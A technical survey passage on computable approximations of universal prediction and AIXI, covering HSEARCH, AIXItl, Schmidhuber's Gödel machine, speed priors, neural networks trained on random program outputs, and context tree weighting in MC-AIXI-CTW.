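The factor 5 comes from the runner. Suppose the lowest bound is 1,024 steps. A run finishes only if it is longer than its program's running time, so in the worst case the runner needs a run of 2,048 steps. Its runs then take 4,095 steps in total. Since the runner gets only 80% of the time, HSEARCH takes about 5,119 steps, just under five times 1,024. Hutter could reduce the factor to slightly more than 4 by giving the runner a larger share, but no further. Schmidhuber gives the factor as $1+\epsilon$, which Hutter's proof does not support.

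The term with $d_p$ is the time the evaluator may need for the bound of $p$. The evaluator has a tenth of the time and spends a fraction $2^{-l(p)-l(t_p)}$ of it on this bound, so the calculation takes $10\cdot2^{l(p)+l(t_p)}$ times as long as it would alone. When the result arrives, the runner may be in the middle of a long run of a slower program. Finishing this run and the next one can multiply the delay by 4. This gives

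$$d_p=40\cdot2^{\,l(p)+l(t_p)},\qquad c_p=40\cdot2^{\,l_{\text{proof}}+1}\cdot O(l_{\text{proof}}^2).$$

The constant $c_p$ is the time the enumerator may need to reach the proof, which has length $l_{\text{proof}}$. There are fewer than $2^{l_{\text{proof}}+1}$ proofs up to that length, and checking each takes at most about $l_{\text{proof}}^2$ steps. The factor 40 arises for the same reason as in $d_p$.

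### The size of the constants

For a proof of 1,000 bits, about the length of 125 characters of text, $c_p$ contains the factor $2^{1001}$, which is about $2\times10^{301}$. If checking a proof takes exactly $1{,}000^2$ steps, $c_p$ is about $9\times10^{308}$. The other constant, $d_p$, is about $7\times10^{76}$ for a 200-bit program with a 50-bit time bound.

HSEARCH spends the time $c_p$ only once if it keeps its list of programs for later inputs. Hutter also hoped that better theorem provers would shorten the search for proofs. More speculatively, he suggested special encodings that make proofs much faster to check. But faster checking alone would not help much, because nearly all of $c_p$ comes from the number of proofs.

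Matrix multiplication illustrates the guarantee and the effect of its constants. The schoolbook method multiplies two $n\times n$ matrices in $n^2(2n-1)$ steps. Strassen's method takes at most $c\,n^{2.81}$ steps for some constant $c$, and the evaluator can calculate this bound in about $\log^2 n$ steps. Given the schoolbook method as $p^*$, HSEARCH therefore takes at most $5c\,n^{2.81}$ steps plus terms that hardly grow with $n$. Unlike Levin search, HSEARCH could also benefit from a method that takes only about $n^2\log n$ steps. If such a method exists and has the required proof, HSEARCH takes at most about 5 times as long as that method on large enough matrices, even if nobody ever discovers it.

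However, HSEARCH would be faster only on matrices too large for anyone to store. It takes $9\times10^{308}$ steps to start up, and the schoolbook method takes that long only on matrices with at least about $10^{103}$ rows. The observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms. Hutter notes that Strassen's method has a milder form of the same problem, because its constant $c$ is so large that the schoolbook method is faster for all matrices that occur in practice.

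The guarantee is weaker when $p$ has no time bound that is both tight and quick to calculate. The evaluator can always use the running time as the bound, by running $p$ and counting its steps. But then $\text{time}(t_p)$ is as large as the running time, so the slowdown is $5+d_p$ instead of 5. In the example above, that is a factor of $10^{76}$, the kind of slowdown HSEARCH was meant to avoid. Hutter gives the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities, as a case where this can happen. The algorithm also cannot be applied to problems without a formal specification.

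### Blum's speed-up theorem

Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no fastest program. For every program that solves such a problem, there is a much faster one, which might take only about the logarithm of the first program's time on all but finitely many inputs. There is a still faster program after that, and so on without end. No program can list this sequence of ever faster programs.

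HSEARCH is nearly as fast as any program with the required proof, which is consistent with this theorem because the faster programs lack such proofs. Suppose we run HSEARCH on one of Blum's problems. Since HSEARCH solves the problem, the theorem implies that another program $q$ solves it in only about the logarithm of HSEARCH's time. If the proof system could show that $q$ solves the problem, HSEARCH would take at most $5+d_q$ times as long as $q$, plus the constant $c_q$. For large running times, that is far less than the exponential gap the theorem requires. The proof system therefore cannot show that $q$ is correct, so HSEARCH's guarantee does not cover it.

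Hutter considers this restriction mild in practice. People who design an algorithm for a well-specified problem usually prove that it works, and they can often prove a good time bound.

The restriction also limits how much speed a longer program can gain. In Blum's sequence, the faster programs keep getting longer. But suppose we give HSEARCH the shortest program provably equivalent to $p^*$ as its specification. HSEARCH's own code adds only a fixed number of bits, so the combination is nearly as short as any provably equivalent program. For large inputs, it is also at most about five times slower than any of them that has a quickly calculated time bound.

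HSEARCH's own proof system cannot prove that HSEARCH is correct. If the system were inconsistent, it could prove anything, including that a wrong program agrees with $p^*$, and HSEARCH might then print a wrong answer. A proof that HSEARCH is always correct would therefore also prove the system consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently strong consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. The first version of the work, Hutter's *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms* (2000), described the combined program as provably equivalent to $p^*$. Hutter dropped the word "provably" in 2002 and credited Peter van Emde Boas with pointing out the subtlety.

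### From bounded environments to bounded policies

HSEARCH needs a specification that some program can meet. No program computes AIXI's choice of action, so that choice cannot serve as the specification. AIXItl therefore uses proofs of a weaker statement, that a policy's value is at least as high as the estimate it outputs.

Hutter first considers a simpler way to limit the computation. The agent could restrict its mixture to environments with programs of at most $l$ bits that run within $t$ steps, and then plan as AIXI does. With 2 actions and 4 percepts, planning 10 steps ahead with $l=30$ and $t=10^6$ takes about $10^{24}$ steps per decision. Hutter argues that the agent would be of little use even if this much computation were feasible. In chess, for example, it is only guaranteed to outperform players who search the whole tree of moves by brute force within the time limit. Such players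 are very weak because they cannot look far ahead. The guarantee does not cover good chess programs, which examine only a small part of the tree.

So Hutter limits the policies instead of the environments. AIXItl considers all programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps per cycle, where a cycle is one exchange of action and percept. In each cycle, every program reads the history and outputs an action and a number $w$, its estimate of the future reward it will obtain if it controls the agent from then on. AIXItl takes the action of the program with the highest $w$.

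Without a further condition, a worthless program could win every time by printing a huge number. AIXItl therefore admits a program $p$ only with a proof that it is a valid approximation:

$$w\le V^{p}_{\xi}(h)\quad\text{for every history }h.$$

Here $V^{p}_{\xi}(h)$ is $p$'s expected total reward under the universal mixture ξ up to the horizon. Hutter leaves out the division by the probability of the history $h$, which lets programs approximate the optimal value from below. The omission does not change which policy is best, because the divisor is the same for all policies.

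The condition must cover histories that $p$ would never have produced itself, because other programs may have chosen the earlier actions. A program may keep its intermediate results from one cycle to the next. Hutter thinks hardly any system of practical interest works without such a memory.

A program can give a provable lower bound on a value that nobody can compute. For example, it can estimate the mixture's probabilities from below for a fixed number of steps, plan with these estimates, and print the best action together with its estimated value. It uses the same estimates in all later cycles. Because the true probabilities are at least as high as the estimates and rewards are never negative, the policy's true value is at least as high as its claim. This holds for any number of steps. With more steps, the claim after any given history approaches the optimal value, although the approach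 may be slower for some histories than for others. A more cautious program can try to prove its claim for the current history in each cycle and, if it fails, claim 0, which is always valid.

### The steps of AIXItl and their cost

Before it first acts, AIXItl goes through a setup phase.

1. Write out all bit strings of length $l_P$ and keep those that are proofs that some program is a valid approximation.
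2. From the programs in these proofs, discard those longer than $l$ bits.
3. Put a time limit on each remaining program. If it has not printed its action and claim within $t$ steps in some cycle, stop it, set its claim to 0 and choose an arbitrary action for it.

After that, every cycle has the same form.

4. Give each program the latest action and percept, and let it continue its computation.
5. Select the program with the highest claim and take its action.
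6. Receive the next percept and return to step 4.

The optimality theorem compares AIXItl with any program of at most $l$ bits that takes at most $t$ steps per cycle and has a validity proof of at most $l_P$ bits. After every history, AIXItl's claim is at least as high as that program's, because AIXItl runs that program too and adopts the highest claim. Hutter therefore calls AIXItl "effectively more or equally intelligent" than the program.

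The setup takes time $O(l_P^2\cdot2^{l_P})$, because there are $2^{l_P}$ strings to check and each check takes about $l_P^2$ steps. Each cycle takes time $O(2^l\cdot t)$, because there may be about $2^l$ programs, each running for $t$ steps. With $l=30$, which allows only programs shorter than four characters of text, and $t=10^6$, one cycle takes about $10^{15}$ steps. That is 34 years at a million steps a second, or 12 days at a billion.

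The setup takes far longer still. A proof about a program has to mention the program, so $l_P$ must be larger than $l$, and Hutter expects it to be much larger. With $l_P=1{,}000$, the setup takes about $10^{307}$ steps. The agent would have to run for about $10^{292}$ cycles to spend as much time acting as it spent on the setup.

The proofs let AIXItl account for environment programs that are too slow to run. An environment may have a short but slow program and an equivalent long but fast one. A mixture restricted by running time leaves out the short program, and with it most of the environment's weight. A policy can instead run the fast program and prove that the slow one behaves the same way. The policy can then include the short program's weight in its claim without running that program.

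### Good policies that AIXItl does not follow

The theorem compares programs by the values they claim, and a valid claim can be far below the true value. Suppose three programs have true values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 but claim 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. AIXItl follows the third program, the worst of them, because it makes the highest claim. Hutter acknowledges that some policies may choose good actions quickly but take unreasonably long to justify them with a high claim. He doubts that, beyond a certain complexity, a policy can choose well without any process of justification, but he concedes that this process may not yield a provable bound on future reward.

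Another limitation is that programs have to continue plans that other programs began. Hutter points out that in chess it is usually hard to take over another player's game halfway through, while replacing the player between games causes no trouble. He expects few problems in environments made up of independent episodes.

This limitation can make the agent lose most of its reward. Suppose program A claims 10 in the first cycle because it is about to start a plan that yields 10 later. Program C could earn 5 in another way and claims 5, so the agent follows A. In the second cycle, A would still carry out its plan but now claims only 0.5, which is valid because a claim only has to avoid being too high. Program B claims 1, so the agent follows B, which abandons the plan and earns 1. The agent followed the highest claim in every cycle, as the theorem guarantees, but it earned less than C would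 have.

This could not happen if each program's claim were never higher than the expected next reward plus its expected next claim. Any program that took over would then claim at least as much as the one it replaced was claiming at that point, so the agent's expected reward would be at least the highest claim it had followed. But valid approximation does not require this condition.

The time limit in step 3 can cause a similar loss. The validity proof applies to a program that runs without interruption. If AIXItl stops the program in a later cycle and substitutes an arbitrary action, the program may earn less than it claimed earlier. One could avoid this by also requiring a proof that the program always stays within the limit.

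A policy may be a valid approximation even if this has no proof of at most $l_P$ bits, or no proof at all. Hutter still expected AIXItl's behaviour to converge to AIXI's "in some sense" as $t$, $l$ and $l_P$ grow. He thought AIXItl could be implemented directly only in toy environments, if at all. He suggested next replacing blind enumeration with a cleverer way of finding programs and proofs, but warned that removing the factor $2^l$ without losing universality would almost certainly be very difficult.

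### The Gödel machine

HSEARCH and AIXItl never change the way they search for proofs, even if a small change would make the search a million times faster. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own software, including its proof search, once it has proved that the rewrite would be beneficial. It is named after Kurt Gödel, who constructed self-referential formulas in 1931.

The machine starts with a solver and a proof searcher. The solver interacts with the environment and can be any program, even AIXItl. The searcher works from a set of axioms that describe

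- how each instruction changes the state of the hardware,
- the machine's own initial software,
- what the builder knows about the environment,
- the costs of computing and acting, and the rewards,
- the rules of arithmetic and probability,
- the utility function, for example the expected sum of rewards until the end of the machine's life.

The software can contain a description of itself without circularity, just as some programs can print their own code.

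While the solver acts, the searcher tests proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs, and divides its time among them as Levin search does. A short program can write a long proof that has a regular structure, so this method finds such a proof much sooner than enumerating proofs by length would. A proof technique cannot write an incorrect proof, because it can extend a proof only through instructions that append an axiom, apply a rule of inference or record an observed part of the machine's state.

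A proof technique can also propose a rewrite. The machine executes the rewrite only if the proof ends in a target theorem of the form

$$u(\text{switch at time }t_1)\;>\;u(\text{do not switch at time }t_1),$$

where $u$ is the expected utility. The time $t_1$ must still lie in the future when the searcher finds the proof, because the comparison might no longer hold later.

Schmidhuber proved that, if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine executes in this way is globally optimal, meaning that it is better than waiting for the searcher to find a different one. This holds because the search continues if the machine does not switch, so the right-hand side already includes the benefit of all later rewrites. Suppose a rewrite available now would bring the machine's total reward to 100. The present software would earn 90 if it never changed, but its searcher will soon find another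 rewrite that brings the total to 120. If adopting the first rewrite rules out the second, not switching is worth 120. The target theorem for the first rewrite is then false, and the searcher cannot prove it from true axioms.

The machine does not need to calculate either side exactly. If a rewrite makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast and takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, it may be easy to prove that switching is better. Schmidhuber also gives an example in which AIXItl is the initial solver and the environment gives the highest reward for pressing a lever again and again. A short proof can show that the machine should abandon AIXItl's long setup and start pressing the lever. If nothing else could increase its reward, the machine might delete its proof searcher too.

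The machine can change its utility function too, but only if the new one is better by the standard of the old one. It therefore cannot switch to a function just because it gives large rewards for nothing.

### What its optimality depends on

The theorem covers only rewrites for which the machine has found a proof, and it does not guarantee that the machine will ever find one. Schmidhuber notes that some environments and utility functions can be constructed so that no target theorem has a proof. In such cases, the machine keeps its initial solver and spends part of its time on a search that never succeeds.

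The Gödel machine's initial proof searcher affects which rewrite counts as optimal, because the alternative to switching now is whatever that searcher would find later. It also determines how long the machine waits for its first improvement. If proof techniques are written in a set of 50 instructions, a particular 20-instruction technique has probability $50^{-20}$. The search may then take about $10^{34}$ times as long as running that technique. Schmidhuber criticises HSEARCH and AIXItl because they can never reduce their huge constants. The Gödel machine can reduce its own, but only after it finds a useful rewrite. He leaves open which theorems a builder should add to the axioms to keep the initial search short.

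The axioms also have to be true. If they describe the environment wrongly, a valid proof can lead to a harmful rewrite, even if the axioms are consistent. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the optimality guarantee to another self-modifying program. It states that this program's axioms and utility function also come from outside, as data the program can read but not change.

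Blum's theorem and Rice's theorem both suggest that useful proofs may be rare. Rice's theorem shows that no program can decide a non-trivial property of the functions that arbitrary programs compute. Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, accepts that a Gödel machine has to ignore improvements it cannot prove, but argues that people could not do much about such improvements either. In the earlier paper, he adds that Rice's theorem concerns functions with infinitely many inputs, whereas a real machine encounters only a limited number of events in its lifetime. This is a fair reply to the objection from Rice's theorem. The comparison with people is weaker, because people often adopt an improvement after trying it out, without proof. A Gödel machine can use such evidence only if its axioms specify how the evidence affects expected utility.

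A more specific difficulty arises when the machine considers replacing its proof searcher. It could justify the replacement by arguing that the new searcher will make only changes it has proved useful, that whatever the searcher proves is true, and that its changes will therefore be useful. But the machine may be unable to prove the second step. By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) cites 2013 work on it by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, who studied how an agent can reason about its successors without becoming inconsistent or too conservative to change.

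Schmidhuber says later changes are no problem, since a proof of the target theorem already takes account of everything that follows from the rewrite. That is correct once the machine has such a proof, but the Löbian obstacle suggests the machine will not find one for many changes to its proof searcher. A rewrite that only speeds up the searcher may avoid this difficulty, if the machine can show directly that the new version will find the same proofs sooner.

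### Attempts to build a Gödel machine

*A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2011) considers how to build a Gödel machine. In the interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Steunebrink said the machine was still under construction, but he considered one technical problem solved, which was how to let a program inspect and modify running code, including its own, at almost any time.

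He had built a system called Sleight for this purpose. It divides a computation into very small blocks and can be interrupted between any two of them, or about 50 million times a second on an average desktop computer of the time. Programs in Sleight can read and change the source code, variables and record of running procedures of any program, including themselves. A program can easily disable itself this way, but it cannot crash the system.

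The work on proofs was unfinished. Steunebrink was still trying to describe the system's rules of operation within a program that the system itself runs, and he named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. He also did not know how well existing theorem provers would work, because they normally reason about things that stay fixed during the proof. A Gödel machine's prover has to reason about running code that includes the prover itself and has limited time and memory. Steunebrink was not very optimistic about simply starting such a machine and waiting for it to improve. He was also working on another system that would grow from a small program under human supervision, with regular tests and corrections.

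*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) still described Schmidhuber's original design as a theoretical construct. Later systems accept rewrites based on tests instead of proofs. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) limit the probability of ever accepting a rewrite that is not an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score on a set of programming tasks from 20% to 50%, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026).

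## Predicting with a penalty on running time: speed priors

Solomonoff's prior $M$ is incomputable because a short program has a large weight but may take any amount of time to print its next symbol. A speed prior also sums over all programs, but it gives less weight to those that take longer. After a given amount of computation, the unfinished programs can add at most a small, known amount to the sum. A computer can therefore calculate the sum to any chosen accuracy without proving anything about the programs.

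### Two ways to discount slow programs

Schmidhuber built the first speed prior from the phases of Levin search. Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before, so he gave it half the weight:

$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x)=\sum_{i\ge1}2^{-i}\sum_{p\,\to_i\,x}2^{-|p|}.$$

The inner sum covers the programs $p$ that print $x$ in phase $i$, and $|p|$ is the length of $p$ in bits.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proposed a more direct variant. They divide each program's usual weight by $t(p,x)$, the number of steps it takes to print $x$:

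$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\,\to\,x}\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}.$$

The name comes from Levin complexity, because each program's weight is $2^{-(|p|+\log_2 t)}$. Up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's prior is the same sum with $2^{-2|p|}$ in place of $2^{-|p|}$. Length counts twice in his prior because a longer program first succeeds in a later phase and also has less weight within that phase.

Suppose two programs have both printed the data so far but will continue differently. One is 10 bits long and took $2^{20}$ steps, while the other is 24 bits long and took $2^5$ steps.

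| Prior | 10 bits, $2^{20}$ steps | 24 bits, $2^5$ steps | Favoured program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's $M$ | $2^{-10}$ | $2^{-24}$ | the shorter, 16,384 to 1 |
| Schmidhuber's $S_{\text{Fast}}$ | about $2^{-40}$ | about $2^{-53}$ | the shorter, about 8,192 to 1 |
| $S_{Kt}$ | $2^{-30}$ | $2^{-29}$ | the longer, 2 to 1 |

Only $S_{Kt}$ reverses the order in this example. Schmidhuber's prior penalises running time too, but here the double penalty on length outweighs it.

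### What each prior learns to predict

The first case is a sequence that some program $p$ prints without any randomness. The predictor guesses the bit that the prior makes more likely. Whenever it is wrong, the prior gave the true bit a probability of at most 1/2, so each error at least halves the probability of the sequence. But $S_{Kt}$ never falls below $2^{-|p|}/t$, so the predictor makes at most $|p|+\log_2 t$ errors. For Schmidhuber's prior, the limit is $2|p|+\log_2 t$.

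If a 1,000-bit program prints $n$ symbols in $n^2$ steps, these limits are about 1,040 and 2,040 errors in the first million symbols. The limit for Solomonoff's prior is 1,000. The limits for the speed priors keep growing with $n$, but only logarithmically if the running time is polynomial.

For random sequences, Filan and colleagues proved a bound only for $S_{Kt}$. Suppose a distribution μ generates the data, and a program can calculate its probabilities to within a constant factor in polynomial time. Let each prediction incur a loss between 0 and 1. Write $L_S$ for the expected total loss of the predictor that uses $S_{Kt}$, and $L_\mu$ for that of a predictor that knows μ. After $n$ symbols,

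$$L_S-L_\mu\;\le\;2D_n+2\sqrt{L_\mu D_n},\qquad D_n=O(\log n).$$

Here $D_n$ is the relative entropy, the expected logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that μ and $S_{Kt}$ give to the data. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, even a predictor that uses the true probabilities makes about 100,000 errors in a million flips. If $D_n$ is 20, $S_{Kt}$ makes at most about 2,870 more errors than that. The constant in $O(\log n)$ depends on μ, so the theorem does not determine when $D_n$ reaches 20.

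The proof turns random data into the output of a program that consists of a fixed decoder for μ followed by a code for the string. The code for a string $x$ of probability $\mu(x)$ is about $-\log_2\mu(x)$ bits long, so the program's length contributes a weight of about $\mu(x)$. Dividing this weight by a polynomial running time adds only a logarithmic term to $D_n$.

In Schmidhuber's prior, the length of the code counts twice, so the same argument gives only $\mu(x)^2$. For $n$ flips of a fair coin, that is $2^{-2n}$ instead of $2^{-n}$. $D_n$ can then grow in proportion to $n$, which makes the bound useless.

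This does not prove that Schmidhuber's prior predicts random data badly. With a fair coin, heads and tails lose probability equally, so their ratio could still be right. But if the prior squared the probabilities of the biased coin, the odds for heads would rise from 9:1 to 81:1. Filan and colleagues suspected that their result does not hold for Schmidhuber's prior on random sequences, but left the question open.

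### The time needed to compute them

The table gives their results on calculating each prior to within a fixed percentage.

| | Upper bound, any string of length $n$ | Polynomial time for every string? | Along a sequence computable in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_{\text{Fast}}$ | exponential, $2^{O(n)}$ | impossible | polynomial |
| $S_{Kt}$ | doubly exponential, $2^{2^{O(n)}}$ | impossible | exponential in a polynomial, $2^{n^{O(1)}}$ |

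The impossibility proof uses a sequence that always differs from the prediction, as in the proof that $M$ is incomputable. If a program could calculate either prior in polynomial time, another could print this sequence in polynomial time. The prior would then have to predict the sequence with few errors, which contradicts the fact that its prediction is wrong at every symbol.

$S_{Kt}$ has the worse upper bound because of long programs that finish quickly. After $k$ phases, all later phases together can add at most $2^{-k}$ to $S_{\text{Fast}}$. For $S_{Kt}$, the $2^{k+1}$ programs of length $k+1$ each take at least $k+1$ steps to read, but together they could still add $1/(k+1)$, which shrinks very slowly.

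The method of Filan and colleagues needs about 27 phases, or 7 billion steps ignoring polynomial factors, to compute $S_{\text{Fast}}$ to an accuracy of 1% for a 10-bit string with no short description. At a million steps a second, that takes about two hours, and a 20-bit string takes about 410 years. For $S_{Kt}$ and the 10-bit string, the number of steps has more than 61,000 digits. A faster method might exist, since the lower bound only rules out polynomial time.

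Even the polynomial entry in the table omits a large constant factor. If the shortest fast program for the sequence has 100 bits, the bound contains a factor of $2^{200}$, or about $10^{60}$. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) avoids the full sum by defining a speed prior for programs of one fixed length.

A predictor that Vovk introduced in 1989 runs in polynomial time, but its user has to fix a polynomial limit on the environment's running time beforehand. The predictor may fail in any environment that exceeds this limit. $S_{Kt}$ handles environments with any polynomial running time without a limit chosen in advance, but it takes far longer to compute.

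An agent also has to plan, and a speed prior does not reduce the number of possible futures. Even if the prior's values took no time to compute, expectimax would still have to search the same enormous tree.

### Is the world cheap to compute?

Schmidhuber justified his prior by postulating, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, that all data strings that take longer than time $t$ to compute should together have a probability inversely proportional to $t$. *The New AI* weakens this to "at most inversely proportional". He reasoned that whatever computes the world has limited resources, so data that need twice the computation should be half as likely.

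If the postulate is true, Schmidhuber's predictor loses little compared with one that knows the actual prior. But the postulate is a strong claim. It gives all strings that need more than $10^{30}$ steps a combined probability of about $10^{-30}$ or less, and Schmidhuber derives this from an assumption about resources, not from observations.

A large but fixed amount of computation in the true law does little harm to the predictions, though it makes them very slow to compute. In the first example, suppose the 10-bit program is the true one. $S_{Kt}$ initially gives the false program twice the weight, but that program is eliminated at its first wrong prediction. Other fast programs may cause errors later, but by the time the true program has taken $2^{20}$ steps, there have been at most 30 errors, compared with at most 10 for Solomonoff's prior. A law that needs $2^{60}$ steps once and then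 runs quickly raises the limit on errors by only about 60.

The objection is serious when the running time grows exponentially with the length of the data. The limit on errors then rises by about one per symbol, so it guarantees nothing. The predictor fails forever on some sequences. A short program can print such a sequence in exponential time by calculating Schmidhuber's prior to within 1% and always choosing the less likely symbol. A predictor using Solomonoff's prior would make no more errors on this sequence than the program has bits.

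Speed priors have a better justification that does not depend on the postulate. Every computable predictor fails on some computable sequences, and a speed prior fails on those whose laws take too long to run. A builder with limited computing time could not have used those laws anyway. The theorems of Filan and colleagues support this view because they hold in every environment that meets their conditions, however rare such environments are.

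### Training networks on the outputs of random programs

Another way to approximate universal prediction is to do most of the computation beforehand. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generated random programs, ran them, and trained neural networks to predict the next symbol of each output. The networks' weights stay fixed after training, so they have to infer the kind of sequence from the symbols so far.

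The method works in principle because the best prediction after a given beginning is how often each symbol followed it in training. With the four-program toy machine from the first section, 4/7 of the outputs that begin with 0 continue with another 0. These frequencies are the predictions of Solomonoff's prior for that machine. Sampling programs is easy, and the network does not have to compute the sum over programs.

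In practice, training has to stop programs that run too long. Grau-Moya and colleagues allowed each program 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 output symbols, in a language with seven instructions. So this method also excludes slow programs, but with a fixed limit instead of a gradual penalty. As the limits and the amount of data grow, the training frequencies converge to Solomonoff's rescaled prior. The network's predictions converge to those of that prior only if the network is large enough to represent them and training finds the right weights.

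They also proved that, under mild conditions, any computable distribution that gives every program some probability leads to a universal prior, so programs need not come from fair coin flips. Choosing a better distribution gave them 137 times as many interesting programs.

The study compared five kinds of network in three sizes, each trained on 64 million sequences, and used three families of data.

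- The first consists of random sources in which each symbol depends on a varying number of recent symbols. An exact optimal predictor exists for these, context tree weighting. The largest Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, matched it, as did the largest LSTM, an older type that reads one symbol at a time.
- The second combines 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The largest Transformer did best.
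- The third consists of the outputs of random programs. Every network beat a limit calculated from the length of the program behind each sequence, but this limit is loose, and nobody can calculate the ideal predictions for comparison.

Networks trained only on random programs also did better than random guessing on the other two families, though the gain in accuracy on the algorithmic tasks was small. When the sequences were four times as long as in training, the Transformers failed, while the LSTMs did best on the random sources. The test on random sources is the strongest evidence of near-optimal prediction, but it used a small class of models, and the networks were trained on that class. Grau-Moya and colleagues do not claim that their networks are universal.

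### Later networks and the effect of training errors

*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) replaced the random programs with random neural networks. Each network transforms a string of noise, and its output goes back into a pool from which later networks draw their input. A Transformer trained on these outputs did better than chance at predicting six simple datasets it had not been trained on, and larger models did better still. On some datasets it beat a model that predicts each character from up to five preceding ones. Further training on real data was also faster than training from scratch.

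Bloem proved that enough rounds of random transformation can imitate any fixed number of steps of a universal machine, but the guaranteed share of outputs produced this way shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. For a program that takes 1,000 steps, $S_{Kt}$ divides the weight by 1,000, whereas Bloem's guarantee multiplies it by a small constant 1,000 times. The guarantee is only a lower bound, so the actual share may be higher.

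*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) also reports that training without natural data improved predictions on natural data. The paper doesn't propose this training as a replacement for natural data, which contains facts that random programs are unlikely to produce.

Real networks fall short of the ideally trained networks that theory describes. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, review the argument that training on varied data leads to Bayesian prediction. They also cite Falck and colleagues, who found that large language models violate a condition that Bayesian predictors satisfy when the order of the data does not matter. The ideal cannot be reached anyway. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes an ideal method for learning universal priors and notes that it is as incomputable as Solomonoff's.

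Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how much a small training error can increase the network's prediction error. Suppose the network's expected total log-loss over all training data exceeds the minimum by $\eta$ bits. Then, in an environment of complexity $K$, its total squared error can be of order $K+\eta\,2^{K}$, while the ideal predictor's is of order $K$.

The extra errors can be concentrated after a rare beginning. Suppose a beginning has probability $2^{-30}$ in the training data. Replacing one later prediction with a coin flip then adds at most $2^{-30}$ bits to the expected loss, so with $\eta=0.001$ the network can guess at random for over a million symbols after that beginning. In an environment that always starts this way, it will guess at random every time, but the average extra error, with environments weighted by their share of the training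 data, is only of order $\eta$. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that the network predicts well in rare environments, which Solomonoff's guarantee does cover.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) reports a large failure on simple data. It calculates an exact mixture over 177,591 short programs and compares it with a network trained on samples from the same class. The network did 112.4 bits worse than a standard code that ignores the order of the symbols. It was still losing 5.1 bits per symbol to that code, which means it gave the true symbol about 1/34 of the probability that the code did. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks that were near-optimal, so success seems to depend heavily on the data and the training.

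A builder can reduce the risk by giving important but rare environments a larger share of the training data. Li and Teng show that if no environment is more than $C$ times as common in use as in training, the network's average total error exceeds that of an ideal Bayesian predictor by at most an amount of order $\log C+C\eta$. With $C=1{,}000$ and $\eta=0.001$, the two terms are about 10 and 1.

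## Restricting the models and sampling the plans: MC-AIXI-CTW

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) introduced MC-AIXI-CTW, an agent that gives up the generality of speed priors, which keep every program in the mixture. It mixes only over models that predict each bit from a limited number of recent bits, and it plans by sampling possible futures rather than examining all of them. The paper presented it as the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. The agent learned small games and mazes from scratch on a workstation.

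### Averaging over all context trees

The simplest predictor just counts. If one bit value has occurred $a$ times and the other $b$ times, the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator gives the first value the probability

$$\frac{a+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

of coming next. With no data this is 1/2, and after three ones and no zeros it gives a one 7/8. It never reaches 0 or 1, so no bit can be impossible. The probability of a whole string is the product of the successive estimates.

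The next bit usually depends on earlier bits. A context tree sorts histories by reading them backwards from the most recent bit, and each leaf keeps its own counts. For example, one leaf might cover histories ending in 1, another those ending in 00, and a third those ending in 10. The builder sets a maximum depth $D$.

The right tree is unknown, so the agent mixes over all of them. There are 2 trees of depth at most 1, 5 of depth at most 2 and 26 of depth at most 3. The number of trees of depth at most 32 has about 760 million digits. Context tree weighting, which Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens published in 1995, computes the exact mixture at that depth by updating only 33 nodes for each new bit.

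The method stores one full tree of depth $D$ and keeps counts at every node, not just at the leaves. Write $P_{\text{KT}}(n)$ for the probability that the estimator at node $n$ gives to all the bits seen in that context. The method then combines the nodes from the bottom up:

$$P(n)=\begin{cases}P_{\text{KT}}(n) & \text{at depth } D,\\[2pt] \tfrac12P_{\text{KT}}(n)+\tfrac12P(n0)\,P(n1) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

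The first term covers the case where the node is a leaf, and the second covers the case where it splits on the bit one step further back. Multiplying the sums for the two branches pairs every subtree on one side with every subtree on the other, so the value at the root is a sum over all the trees. The factors of 1/2 act as the prior. Each decision to split a node or leave it whole takes one bit to encode, so larger trees generally start with less weight.

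For example, take a tree of depth 1 and the string 01010. The first 0 serves only as context, so the bits to predict are 1, 0, 1, 0.

- Ignoring the context, the estimates for these four bits are 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/8. Their product is 3/128.
- A one followed each of the first two zeros, so the node for context 0 gives $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34=\tfrac38$.
- A zero followed each of the two ones, so the node for context 1 also gives 3/8.

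The value at the root is

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{3}{128}+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac38\cdot\tfrac38=\tfrac{3}{256}+\tfrac{18}{256}=\tfrac{21}{256}.$$

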